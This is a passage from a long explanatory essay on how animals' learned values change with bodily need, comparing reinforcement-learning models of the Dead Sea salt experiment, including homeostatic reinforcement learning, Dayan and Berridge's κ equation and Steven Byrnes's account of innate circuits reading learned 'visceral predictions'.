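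Dayan and Berridge work out in an appendix that the brain must also separate the reward it expects next from everything it expects later, and must have learned which situation follows which. Together with the identity of the outcome, this amounts to a world model. κ must depend on the animal's state during training as well as its current state. A rat that had learned about the lever while it needed salt would already value the lever highly, so the same need should not raise that value again. The κ equation therefore describes how much a value changes but does not explain the process that changes it.

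The full equation also has a limited reach:

value of the cue = r̃ + γV(next situation)

κ adjusts only the reward that comes next, and the cached value V covers everything after it. Dayan and Berridge compare this to a chess program that searches a few moves ahead and then relies on a stored estimate of the position.

Suppose that a light always comes on before the lever, that γ is 1, and that the lever and the squirt count as a single step. No salt directly follows the light, so κ does not change the light's value, which remains at the lever's old value of −1. When the rat first encountered both cues in the new state, the light would repel it and the lever would attract it. A rat that searched its world model as far as the salt would be attracted to both.

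This short reach may support the equation. Hunger and illness immediately changed the last action in a two-action chain but did not change the first. Dayan and Berridge cite similar results with cues, in which revaluing an outcome immediately changed the response to the cue just before it, but had less effect on the response to a cue that animals had learned about only through that cue. Putting a light before the salt lever would show whether the same is true of a new need for salt.

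### Reward as the repair of a deficit

A theory can define reward by what an outcome does for the body, instead of adjusting an old reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning takes this approach, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out as a general theory of motivated behaviour in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The body has a set point for each variable it regulates, such as sodium. A drive function measures how far the body is from its set points, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

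In the simplest version there is one variable, and the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the animal is x units short and receives a dose k, then

reward = x² − (x − k)² = 2xk − k²

At the set point, a dose of 2 raises the drive from 0 to 4, so its reward is −4. When the animal is 5 units short, the same dose lowers the drive from 25 to 9, so its reward is +16. If the squirt from the lever in the example supplies a dose of 1, it is worth −1 at the set point and +1.5 when the rat is 1.25 units short.

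The sign now changes without a second equation, and x is a bodily quantity that an experimenter could in principle measure. For these reasons, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) presents the theory as an improvement on earlier models of incentive salience, which it calls ad hoc.

The definition also connects reward to survival. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. The proof is short. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so the total is

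D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so the animal can increase the total only by reducing the later drives. If γ were 1, the second term would be zero for any animal that eventually reached its set point, and a slow recovery would give the same total as a fast one. The proof therefore requires discounting, as Yoshida and colleagues note.

With several needs, the shape of the drive function starts to matter. Yoshida and colleagues use the general form

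D = (Σ|xᵢ|ᵃ)^(1/b)

where xᵢ is the distance from the set point for need i. If a is 2 and b is 1, this is the sum of the squared distances, and a lack of sodium has no effect on the reward of sugar. Yoshida and colleagues prefer values with a > b > 1, for which one unmet need reduces the reward of anything that serves another. A rat short of sodium should then find the sugar lever less attractive, but Robinson and Berridge's rats approached it as much as before. The simpler sum fits that result better, although other experiments that Yoshida and colleagues cite did find competition between needs.

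### Can a cached homeostatic value reverse at once?

Duriez and colleagues applied the theory to sodium appetite. Their first problem was timing, because an animal tastes salt well before it absorbs any. In their model, the reward therefore depends on an estimate, K̂, of how much sodium a taste will supply:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

Here H is the body's present sodium level. The animal corrects the estimate as it finds out what the drink supplied. Duriez and colleagues assume that the estimate starts above zero because rats are born expecting a salty taste to supply sodium, which would explain the dopamine response to the first infusion of salt. They also give lithium chloride the same starting estimate as table salt.

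Duriez and colleagues then simulated a ten-minute test in which rats short of sodium chose between two bottles. They adjusted the model until potassium chloride made up about a tenth of what the simulated rats drank when the other bottle held table salt, as in real rats. When lithium chloride replaced potassium chloride, the simulated rats chose each bottle about 40% of the time and otherwise drank nothing. The model's prediction errors resembled the dopamine responses that researchers had recorded. The dopamine result is the most informative of these, because the team fitted the model to the preference for sodium over potassium and built it to treat lithium and sodium equally.

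Every simulated rat in this test was short of sodium from the start, so none had to use something it had learned before the need began. The equations show what would happen if it did. The model caches the value v of each action and updates it after the animal acts:

v ← v + ε(reward − v − cost)

ε is the learning rate, and the cost stands for the effort of reaching the spout and drinking. Suppose a rat with enough sodium has learned that drinking from the spout is worth −1, and that the cost is negligible. When the rat becomes depleted, v is still −1, because the sodium level does not appear in v. If the rat happens to drink anyway, the reward is now +1.5, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value rises to 0.25. The reversal comes only after the taste.

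Duriez and colleagues write that the internal state modulates action values dynamically and that their theory therefore accounts for incentive salience. But in these equations, the state modulates the rewards that train the values, and an old value does not change until the animal acts again. The equations therefore cannot explain why a rat runs to the salt lever before tasting anything.

The other half of the model, the reward formula, comes much closer. If the lever brought K̂ to mind, the brain could immediately put K̂ and the present sodium level into the formula. The result would be −1 in the normal state and +1.5 in the new one, without the rat tasting anything. The model lacks only a learned link from the lever to the taste.

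Most work on homeostatic reinforcement learning has left out such links. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to shiver when a bell predicted cold, but only after repeatedly experiencing the cold after the bell. Yoshida and colleagues suggest studying animals that know how their bodies work and what they need, but have to discover what the world contains. A rat with this knowledge could pass the lever test once it had learned that the lever signals salt.

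### Looking ahead to a taste the rat has never enjoyed

Dayan and Berridge propose that Pavlovian cues can draw on a world model directly. For a cue followed by a single outcome, the calculation is:

value of the cue in the present state = Σ P(outcome | cue) × r(outcome, present state)

The rat learns the probabilities, P, from the pairings. If salt always follows the salt lever, the lever's value equals the reward of salt in the present state. The formula identifies the correct lever without another rule, because the sugar lever leads to a different outcome and the control lever leads to none.

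The last term is hard to calculate because the rat has no memory of how rewarding salt is in the new state. Dayan and Berridge's equations give the right answer if some part of the brain can supply this reward without learning it first. Dayan and Berridge don't specify how it could do so, and they write that nobody has yet proposed a complete algorithm.

One suggestion goes back to Pavlov, who thought that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory regions of the brain as the outcome. The circuits that evaluate real salt could then respond in much the same way to the predicted taste, and the rat would not need to remember ever enjoying salt. This idea fits well with the rats that licked their lips and paws when they saw the lever. It is also simple enough to be plausible in a rat without a neocortex.

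The cue only partly substitutes for the outcome, however. When another rat's arrival predicted food, hungry rats approached and groomed that rat but did not try to eat it. So the cue seems to acquire some of the outcome's appeal, but the animal's response still depends on what the cue is. Byrnes means a narrower signal, a forecast of one particular bodily event such as a salty taste.

Hungry rats trained to earn sugar water do not immediately prefer it when they become thirsty, which is puzzling if the brain can evaluate a predicted outcome in a state it has never experienced. Dayan and Berridge mention an explanation by Daw and colleagues, that the rats may calculate the new value correctly but be unsure of it because the state is unfamiliar. An older cached value would then control their behaviour until they have tasted the sugar water while thirsty. Predictions from Pavlovian cues might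 be less uncertain because the rat doesn't also have to judge whether its own action produces the outcome.

This explanation is not very convincing. Sodium need was at least as new to Robinson and Berridge's rats as thirst was to the rats in the thirst experiments, so they should have been very uncertain about salt too. Training in the thirst experiments was also short, which made habit an unlikely cause and left little time for a strong cached value to form.

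Dayan and Berridge also suggest that predictions may lose detail with long training, which they call defocusing. A cue that once predicted a particular food might come to predict only something tasty. Making that food unattractive would then have little effect on the animal's response to the cue, even though the animal was still using a world model. The salt lever's prediction evidently kept its detail through at least 50 pairings, since the need for salt changed the response to that lever alone. If defocusing is real, much longer training should weaken the reversal.

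### Separate predictions for separate needs

A rat could avoid searching a world model if it cached several numbers for each cue instead of one. Beren Millidge and colleagues call these numbers reward bases. The animal keeps one value for each kind of reward, trains each with its own prediction error, and adds them together with weights that depend on its present needs:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The total changes as soon as a weight changes, even though every V is an ordinary cached value. The values also pass backwards along a chain of events, so a light that came before the salt lever would have its own sodium prediction. The light should then become attractive along with the lever, contrary to what the κ equation predicts.

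Smith and Read (2018) used a calculation of this kind in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* to answer an objection to simpler theories. Rats short of sodium find a very strong salt solution attractive, but they still prefer a moderate one. If value were simply the need for sodium multiplied by the sodium on offer, the rats should prefer the stronger solution whenever they needed sodium.

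They suggest that a salty drink has a good and a bad feature, which the brain weights separately. The bad feature could be the danger of too much sodium in the blood, the loss of water, or an inborn disgust at a strong salty taste. In their example, the moderate solution has a sodium value of 0.5 and no bad feature. The strong solution has a sodium value of 1 and a bad feature of −1, with a constant weight of 2. The table shows each solution's total value as the weight on sodium rises, and its last row extends their example.

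| Weight on sodium | Value of moderate solution | Value of strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much sodium) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 (some need) | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 (strong need) | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 (stronger still) | 2.5 | 3 |

From the second row to the third, the value of the strong solution rises from −1 to +1, but the value of the moderate one remains higher. A single multiplicative rule therefore explains both the reversal and the preference. Smith and Read also multiply each value by the strength of its cue. This explains why a rat would pursue the strong solution in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, where no lever offered a milder one. Sugar has its own term in the sum, which the need for salt does not change.

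When the weight on sodium exceeds 4, the strong solution overtakes the moderate one. Smith and Read acknowledge this but say that a need this great is probably outside the range of a living animal. They may be right, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, so the numbers can't show where the limit is.

The biology supports separate weights for attraction and aversion, but it makes the limit more of a problem. Smith and Read hold the weight on aversion constant, whereas the Ptger3 neurons reduce aversion when the animal needs sodium. If that weight fell from 2 to 1, the strong solution would have a higher value than the moderate one once the weight on sodium passed 2. The rats must therefore keep much of their aversion to continue preferring the moderate solution.

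Homeostatic reinforcement learning offers a different explanation. Its reward is greatest when the dose exactly makes up the deficit, so a strong solution could be less rewarding because it supplies too much salt. This is unlikely for single squirts. After the usual loss of about 120 milligrams of salt, a squirt of 9% solution would bring a rat closer to its set point than an equal squirt of 3% solution unless each squirt was larger than 2 millilitres, which is a very large mouthful for a rat. Overshooting could matter more when rats drink freely from a bottle.

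To make separate predictions, a rat that has enough sodium must also learn from the salty squirt both that the lever predicts something nasty and that it predicts sodium. The rat has no use for the second prediction at the time, so its brain must have a teaching signal for sodium that works whether or not the rat needs any. Evolution could plausibly provide such signals for a few nutrients with a distinctive taste, but probably not for every outcome an animal might one day need.

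This may help explain the results on thirst. If rats kept a separate prediction for water, those that had learned to earn sugar water while hungry should have preferred it as soon as they were thirsty. They did so only when the sugar water was dilute. Perhaps a strong sugar solution does not taste enough like water to train the water prediction, though this is a guess.

### When the need also controls learning

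In van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, the need for a nutrient affects how much an animal learns as well as how it values what it has learned. Their formula for the usefulness of a dose k to an animal that is x units short is

U = xk − k²/2

This is half of the squared-distance reward above. A dose of about 1.41 is worth −1 at the set point and +1.5 when the animal is about 1.77 units below it.

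van Swieten and Bogacz propose that the brain stores the two parts of the formula in different neurons of the striatum. "Go" neurons promote an action and learn its benefit, k. "Nogo" neurons hold the action back and learn its cost, k²/2. Dopamine excites the first group and inhibits the second, so a rise in dopamine can represent a greater need by giving more weight to the benefit. In their simulations, animals that experienced an outcome at varying levels of need learned both parts correctly. If the rat had learned about the salt lever in this way, its value would go from −1 to +1.5 as soon as the need arose.

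But Robinson and Berridge's rats had encountered the lever only when they had enough sodium in their bodies. In the learning rule that follows most directly from the formula, the change in the Go neurons is proportional to x. At the set point, x is 0, so these neurons learn nothing about salt, while the Nogo neurons learn its full drawback. If the Go neurons start at zero, the estimate in the new state is 1.77 × 0 − 1, still −1. The rat would have to experience salt while it needed some before the lever could attract it. The rats might have learned something about the benefit of salt from earlier mild shortages of sodium, but not about this lever.

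Van Swieten and Bogacz let the need control learning to explain why Cone and colleagues saw no dopamine response to the salt cue in newly depleted rats. A simpler version of their model, with a single stored estimate V of the outcome, reproduces this result. Its prediction error is x(k − V), where x is the need and k is the actual outcome, and V changes in proportion to x times that error. They set x to 0.2 near the set point and 2 in a depleted rat, so for the same gap between k and V, learning is a hundred times faster in depletion. V is still small after training near the set point, so the dopamine response to the cue, xV, is also small when the rat is first depleted.

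If rats learn about sodium only when they need it, that would explain why the cue evoked no dopamine response at first, but not why the rats rushed to the lever. If they learn about it all the time, the rush is expected, but a dopamine signal that reflected total value should also have appeared on the first encounter. Both findings could be right if the first approach to the lever relies on a prediction that has not yet reached the dopamine neurons.

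Letting dopamine stand for the need is also a problem because a general rise in dopamine would strengthen the benefit of every action, including those that lead to sugar. Smith and Read make this objection to OpAL, an earlier model that also has Go and Nogo systems. Van Swieten and Bogacz consider only one nutrient at a time and say that their theory needs extending to several. The need-specific dopamine responses in hungry and thirsty mice suggest that this is possible.

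### Comparing the calculations

The table compares each calculation with three findings: the salt lever is attractive on the first encounter, moderate salt is preferred to strong salt, and newly thirsty rats don't choose sugar water until they have drunk it while thirsty.

| Calculation | What the rat learns | What it inherits | Salt lever attracts at once | Moderate salt stays better than strong | Thirsty rats must first drink sugar water |
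|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cached value | One number for each cue or action | How rewarding each taste is | No | Yes, but strong salt stays bad | Explains the failure, but not why drinking without the lever helps |
| Additive κ | The cue's value and which outcome it predicts | How each need changes its own κ | Yes | Yes | Covers cues only |
| Homeostatic reward with cached actions (Duriez and colleagues) | Action values and what each taste supplies | Set point, drive function and a first estimate for salty tastes | No | Only if strong salt supplies too much | Explains the failure, but not why drinking without the lever helps |
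| World model (Dayan and Berridge) | Which outcome follows which cue | Some way to evaluate an outcome in a new state | Yes, if the brain has that ability | Depends on how the brain evaluates salt | Yes, if uncertainty leaves an old value in control |
| Separate weighted predictions (Smith and Read) | One prediction for each feature of the outcome | Teaching signals for those features and weights that follow needs | Yes | Yes, up to a limit | No, unless strong sugar water fails to register as water |
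| Need-controlled learning (van Swieten and Bogacz) | Benefit and cost, stored separately | Set point and the effect of need on dopamine | No, after training without the need | Only if strong salt supplies too much | Covers one need at a time |

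## How could innate circuits read what the brain has learned?

Genes can build a circuit that responds to the taste of salt. But in July 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that they cannot wire a reaction to a learned idea, because the idea's location in the brain is not fixed in advance. He compared the brain to artificial neural networks, in which researchers find it hard to locate a learned concept such as "tree". The concept of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the human brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death and responds with fear. Turner inferred that genes cannot hardwire many human values and biases.

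By the same argument, a rat's genes cannot connect its sodium detectors to the neurons that represent "this lever means salt". But genes could supply a way to find neurons without specifying their location in advance. For example, they might encode a few rough examples of a tree, and the developed brain could then search for the neuron that responds most strongly to them. Real salt is better than stored examples, and it lands on the tongue from time to time. An innate circuit detects it, and a learning process can then pick out the brain activity that came just before.

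That is roughly the answer of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. He sets out his account in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of online essays that he was still revising in 2026, and applies it to the salt lever in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The account is a hypothesis that he has argued for mostly outside peer-reviewed journals. Specialists have given him some informal criticism. He thanks Anthony Dickinson, whose thirst experiments he tries to explain, for "devastatingly criticizing" an early draft with a somewhat different thesis.

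### How a taste can train a prediction

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of its volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* describes it as learning "from scratch", meaning its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its innate circuits produce reactions such as goosebumps in the cold and send the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

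The brain processes taste twice, once in the taste area of the cortex and once in a group of neurons in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks the brain needs both, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden cites such duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. The cortex can learn patterns that no gene could anticipate, such as the smell of a particular tree. But those patterns form differently in each animal, so genes can attach innate reactions only to the brainstem's taste signals.

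In his account, the salt lever acquires its new value in five steps:

1. Salt solution lands on the rat's tongue, and innate circuits in the brainstem send out a signal. Byrnes guesses that this signal has to do with reactions such as salivation.
2. The signal reaches a small learning circuit, perhaps in the amygdala. This circuit, the predictor, also receives copies of activity from across the cortex.
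3. The predictor adjusts its connections so that similar cortical activity will make it fire just before the salt arrives.
4. After enough pairings, the predictor fires when the rat sees the lever.
5. Its output travels along a fixed line to an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. This circuit combines the forecast of salt with the signal of sodium need and returns a positive or negative valence for whatever the rat has in mind.

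The cortical neurons that represent the lever can differ from rat to rat, because the predictor finds them by learning. But the output line is the same in every rat, so evolution could connect it to the sodium detectors. The innate circuit contains no information about levers, and activity on this line means salt only because of how the circuit is wired.

Two equations are enough for a minimal version. Let x be 1 when the lever is on the rat's mind and 0 otherwise, let w be the strength of its connection to the predictor, and let s be 1 when salt reaches the tongue:

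prediction p = wx

w ← w + α(s − p)x

With a learning rate α of 0.5, three squirts raise the prediction from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The rule resembles the temporal-difference update, except that s records whether salt arrived, not whether the rat enjoyed it. The rat therefore learns the prediction just as well when the salt is disgusting. Suppose the innate circuit then multiplies p by −1 when the body has enough sodium and by +1.5 when it has too little. Once p is close to 1, the lever's value changes from about −1 to about +1.5 as soon as the body runs short of sodium.

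This would give Dayan and Berridge's world model a way to evaluate an outcome in a state the animal has never experienced, which it lacked. The taste of salt also provides the teaching signal that the models with separate weighted predictions needed.

Byrnes calls these forecasts visceral predictions. They respond to the rat's thoughts, by which he means whatever its cortex is doing, including its plans and memories. In a person, thinking "I'm going to eat this candy now" can trigger a forecast of sweetness before the person looks at the candy. On this view, a cue triggers a forecast of salt because it reliably brings a certain thought to mind, and a new thought also triggers the forecast if it is similar enough to those that came before salt.

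### Two routes to a new value

Byrnes describes two ways a bodily need can change an animal's response to something it has learned about. In the first, the need changes the prediction. Predictors receive information about the state of the body along with their other inputs, so they can learn that a drink is good in one state and not in another. Rats that drank sugar water while thirsty learned that sugar water was good when they were thirsty. They later learned that a lever produced sugar water. This changed only their world model. When they were thirsty again and thought of pressing the lever, the predictor already gave that thought a high valence.

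In the other, the prediction stays the same and the innate response to it changes. Byrnes thinks this happened with the salt lever. The rats expected the same salty taste before and after the injections, but their innate circuits responded differently to that expectation.

| | The prediction changes | The innate response changes |
|---|---|---|
| Experience the animal needs | The outcome, in the present bodily state | The cue and its outcome, in any state |
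| What it must inherit | Signals that evaluate the outcome when it arrives | A rule that links the need to this particular prediction |
| Byrnes's example | Sugar water for thirsty rats that have drunk it while thirsty | The salt lever |

Thirsty rats without that experience could use neither route. Their innate circuits contained the rule that drinking is good when the body lacks water, and their learned world model contained the fact that the lever led to a drink. But when the rats were choosing what to do, no strong forecast of drinking reached the innate circuits, so the rule and the fact were not combined. Byrnes attributes the lack of a strong forecast mainly to the delay and the extra steps before the drink.

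Either route could explain the salt result, because earlier mild shortages could have taught the rats' predictors that salt is good when sodium is low. So someone could accept Byrnes's whole framework and still disagree with him about this experiment.

### When a prediction of valence becomes the valence

A visceral prediction concerns one kind of event, such as a salty taste or a racing heart, while valence is a single overall signal about the current thought. If the valence is positive, the thought lasts and can control the muscles, but if it is negative, another thought replaces it.

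The brain also predicts valence. Byrnes estimates that the valence predictor takes up perhaps 20% of the rodent extended striatum, a group of structures that includes the striatum and part of the amygdala. Each of the hundreds of visceral predictors takes up only a tiny fraction of a percent.

Innate circuits often have no direct evidence about whether a thought is good. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and walking upstairs to fetch a sweater. The walk takes thirty seconds and does nothing to warm him, but he keeps going. He proposes that the innate circuits adopt the predicted valence as the actual valence, which he calls "defer-to-predictor mode". Once the sweater is on, warmth and touch provide direct evidence, and the innate circuits override the prediction with a valence of their own.

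Valence therefore resembles reward when the innate circuits override the prediction, and value when they defer to it. As long as they defer and the thought stays the same, the prediction matches the result and the predictor has nothing to learn. An override creates an error, which trains the predictor.

Overrides also keep false predictions from sustaining themselves forever. Byrnes gives the example of digestive enzymes, which the body starts to produce when it expects food. If no food comes for a long time, an innate circuit stops production whatever the predictor's output, and the predictor learns from the correction. He applies the same idea to the therapist David Burns's story of losing his fear of heights as a teenager by standing on top of a 12-foot ladder for about fifteen minutes. Byrnes suggests that Burns's brainstem eventually shut off the fear because nothing was happening, and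 that this retrained the predictors in his amygdala. Byrnes admits that this feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation".

When the rats first needed salt, their predicted valence for the salt lever would still have been negative, since the lever had always led to something nasty. The need for salt and the forecast of salt would together have made the innate circuits override that learned prediction. Byrnes suspects that real circuits can also combine the learned prediction with the innate circuits' value, for instance by averaging them. If the learned prediction were −1 and the innate value +1.5, equal weights would give only +0.25. The rats found the salt lever nearly as attractive as the sugar lever, so the learned prediction probably had little weight.

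This explains why approaching the lever became worthwhile, but not why the rats gnawed it. Byrnes expects the animals' behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary, because in a Pavlovian experiment the squirt comes whatever they do. The account could explain why the rats approached the lever if the forecast of salt grew stronger as they turned towards it and weaker as they turned away. The gnawing may be an innate response to an expected taste, since the rats nibbled the sugar lever too.

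### Similar proposals

In *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) present a peer-reviewed model, PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), that also gives the amygdala and striatum separate predictions for particular outcomes. They built it to explain brief changes in dopamine firing that the simple prediction error does not explain.

In the simplest temporal-difference models, the dopamine response to the reward shrinks as the response to the cue grows. But in recordings, dopamine neurons respond to both early in training. When more than about four seconds separate the cue from the reward, the response to the reward hardly shrinks even after very long training, although the neurons have learned to respond to the cue.

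PVLV therefore has two learning systems. The amygdala learns which cues lead to reward and triggers bursts of dopamine when they appear. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, learns when to expect the reward and cancels the burst that the reward would otherwise cause. Both systems have competing pathways for evidence that a particular outcome will or will not occur. Because of this, extinction in the model leaves the old association in place and adds an exception to it, which helps to explain why one unexpected reward can restore an extinguished response almost completely.

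The model supports the idea that the brain predicts specific outcomes outside the cortex, but not that innate circuits combine those predictions with a new need. To produce the reversal at the salt lever, a need for sodium would have to change the effect of the salt pathway somewhere between the prediction and behaviour. Byrnes's innate circuits are one place where that could happen.

The two accounts also place long-range predictions in different brain regions. In PVLV, the amygdala makes the predictions that can span a long delay. Byrnes assigns the amygdala many of the visceral predictions, which he expects to fade quickly, and puts the longer-range prediction of valence in the striatum. The models predict somewhat different quantities, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but PVLV doesn't confirm Byrnes's anatomy. The two accounts are also not entirely independent. PVLV came before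 Byrnes's series, but he thanks Tom Hazy and Seth Herd, who helped create PVLV, for criticism of his later essay on the salt lever.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone supports the two-part division in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* and credits it to Byrnes. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, which are measures of error that the brain learns to reduce. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex, so that each species learns what its way of life requires. Byrnes's visceral predictors also learn from many innate signals, but most of them lie outside the cortex and use its activity as input. This difference is partly one of emphasis, because Byrnes places some predictors of nausea in the insula, which is part of the cortex. Marblestone commented on drafts of Byrnes's series, so his support is informed but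 is not independent evidence.

### How well does the anatomy fit?

Byrnes offers five reasons to believe that the brain has banks of predictors connected to innate circuits. Such predictors would be useful, could have evolved, and match what people notice about their own minds. These three reasons make the idea plausible but hardly test it. The other two are that the idea fits the anatomy and the results of conditioning experiments.

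The anatomy of the innate circuit fits this account, because the HSD2 neurons that detect aldosterone lie in the same brainstem nucleus that receives taste signals. A learned prediction of salt could reach the prodynorphin neurons through the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, as the taste of salt does, although nobody seems to have recorded such a prediction there.

Byrnes places the visceral predictors in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. The shell showed the largest increase in Fos when salt-depleted rats saw the lever, but this does not necessarily reflect a prediction of salt.

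Insects have a similar layout. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes regards as its innate counterpart. If insects and mammals inherited this layout from their last common ancestor, it is at least about 700 million years old.

Rats without a neocortex still revalued salt, which is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's account because his predictors get much of their information from the cortex. The account can accommodate this result if the predictors can also use taste signals that bypass the cortex.

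Cone and colleagues' dopamine recordings are a bigger problem for Byrnes's model, in which each predictor sends its output down to the innate circuits and dopamine neurons carry the training signal back up. When the predicted valence is negative but the actual valence has suddenly become positive, the training signal should be large at the first encounter with the cue. Cone and colleagues saw no such response in the accumbens until the rats had experienced the cue with salt that they found good. This counts against the model unless the recordings missed a signal elsewhere.

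### Is there a sharp line between learned and innate parts?

Byrnes acknowledges that his division resembles the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's discredited theory that evolution stacked newer brain layers on top of a reptilian one. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three supposed layers. Byrnes therefore drops MacLean's evolutionary account and claims only that simpler versions of the learning and steering parts existed together from early on.

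The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is more controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), Byrnes lists Randall O'Reilly, one of PVLV's creators, and the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins as people who would probably agree with most of it. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Their research traditions hold that the mind starts with specialised innate structures.

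The explanation of the salt lever does not depend on which side of this argument is right. If rats are born with a cortical concept of salt in a predictable place, genes could connect the need for sodium directly to that concept, without a separate predictor. The rats would still have to learn to associate the metal lever with it. The stricter claim therefore matters for Byrnes's general theory of motivation, but the salt case requires only some fixed connection between what the rat inherits and what it learns.

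Innate circuits also seem to change with experience, since a first sodium depletion strengthens the appetite for salt during the next one. Byrnes compares such changes to updating a variable in a computer program, such as a player's health in a video game, which doesn't require building a model of anything. He would therefore not count them as learning from scratch. On this view, a past shortage can turn up a setting in the hypothalamus or brainstem, but only the Learning Subsystem can learn that a lever predicts salt.

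Orexin neurons in the lateral hypothalamus could be used to test this distinction, because they become active in places that rats associate with drugs or sex. Byrnes's account requires the memory of the place to be stored elsewhere and reach these neurons through a predictor. If the neurons store the association in their own connections, Byrnes has drawn the border between learned and innate circuits in the wrong place. An experimenter could check by preventing those connections from changing during training and then testing whether the neurons still respond to the place.

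Some circuits may combine innate and learned parts. In a discussion under *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes considers a predictor that starts life with useful innate connections and then improves through learning. He mentions output neurons in the fruit fly's learning centre that receive both the usual scrambled inputs and others that seem to bypass the scrambling. He thinks most of his account would still hold in such cases. This seems right for the salt lever, because a predictor that starts with useful connections can still have a fixed output.

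The border also limits how much genes have to specify. A comment on *The heritability of human values* offers a rough guess that describing the innate reward circuits might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants might take millions or billions. The difference illustrates why Byrnes expects evolution to supply a modest set of rules and leave the rest to learning.

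### What would refute it?

The account is easier to fit to past results than to refute. If a new need changes an animal's behaviour at once, the account can explain this by a visceral prediction reaching the innate circuits, and it can explain the lack of an immediate change by the prediction being too weak. Byrnes also allows different predictions to fade at different speeds and generalise in different ways.

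Dickinson recounts that he ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, then drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he went looking for watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. Byrnes took this as evidence that visceral predictions of nausea respond to food close at hand but hardly at all to a distant plan. In January 2026 he added that this was oversimplified, because once Dickinson had tasted the fruit again and gagged, even the distant idea of watermelon would probably have made him nauseous. Byrnes now suggests that there may be several nausea predictors, some of which can train others. This is reasonable, but it makes Byrnes's theory compatible with almost any pattern of delay unless researchers can measure the prediction separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

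Experimenters could test Byrnes's preferred explanation of the salt result, his second route, by recording from neurons that run from the amygdala, the lateral septum or the accumbens shell to the hypothalamus and brainstem. If he is right, some of these neurons should respond specifically to the salt lever while the rat still avoids it, and respond in much the same way when the rat first encounters the lever while short of sodium. Only the innate circuits that receive their signals should respond differently. If the neurons' salt-specific response reversed, or first appeared when the rat needed sodium, then the prediction would have changed and his explanation would be wrong.

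Silencing the same fibres during the first encounter would test whether the rats need them. If a thorough search found the salt-specific fibres and the rats still rushed to the lever with those fibres silenced, the innate circuits could not be receiving the forecast in the way Byrnes proposes.

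## How does a plan several steps long acquire value?

The salt lever comes out eight seconds before the squirt, so a prediction of salt has to cover only a short delay. Someone who wants a cake for next week has to phone a bakery, pay and wait, and none of these steps involves tasting anything. The phone call must still seem worthwhile for the person to make it.

The call could acquire value in three ways. Learning could pass value back from the cake one step at a time. The person could imagine the cake while deciding and evaluate what they imagine. Or a general predictor of value could assign a high value to the thought of calling because similar thoughts have led to good things before.

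### Passing value back along a sequence

The temporal-difference update passes value back only one step per repetition. Suppose an animal always takes the same three steps to a reward of 8, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 1.

| Repetition | Value of first step | Value of second step | Value of third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

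In a three-step sequence, the first step has no value until the third repetition, and in a twenty-step sequence it has none until the twentieth. This is a reasonable account of habits. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes fetching candy from a shelf so often that he might walk there without thinking of candy. But the account cannot explain how someone who has eaten a cake once comes to order another from a bakery they have never phoned.

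The brain may speed up this learning by going over a sequence afterwards. Many neurons in the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that is important for memory, each fire mainly when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, these place cells often fire again in a rapid sequence that matches a path through the maze, sometimes in reverse. Researchers call this replay. Reverse order would be useful because, if the animal in the example updated its values from the last step to the first, a single reward would give the three steps values of 1, 2 and 4.

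Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, reviews the proposal that replay solves this problem by bringing an outcome and the behaviour before it into one brief window. In one experiment he describes, larger rewards were accompanied by more reverse replays but not more forward ones. *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* reports a similar effect. When the reward at one end of a familiar track was larger than at the other, the rate of reverse replay at that end rose from about one every five minutes to about one every 78 seconds.

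Surprise may matter more than the size of the reward in determining which experiences are replayed. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, fitted four versions of a reinforcement learning model to rats' behaviour in a maze. The version that favoured replay of experiences with large prediction errors predicted the behaviour better than versions with random replay, replay biased towards reward, or no replay.

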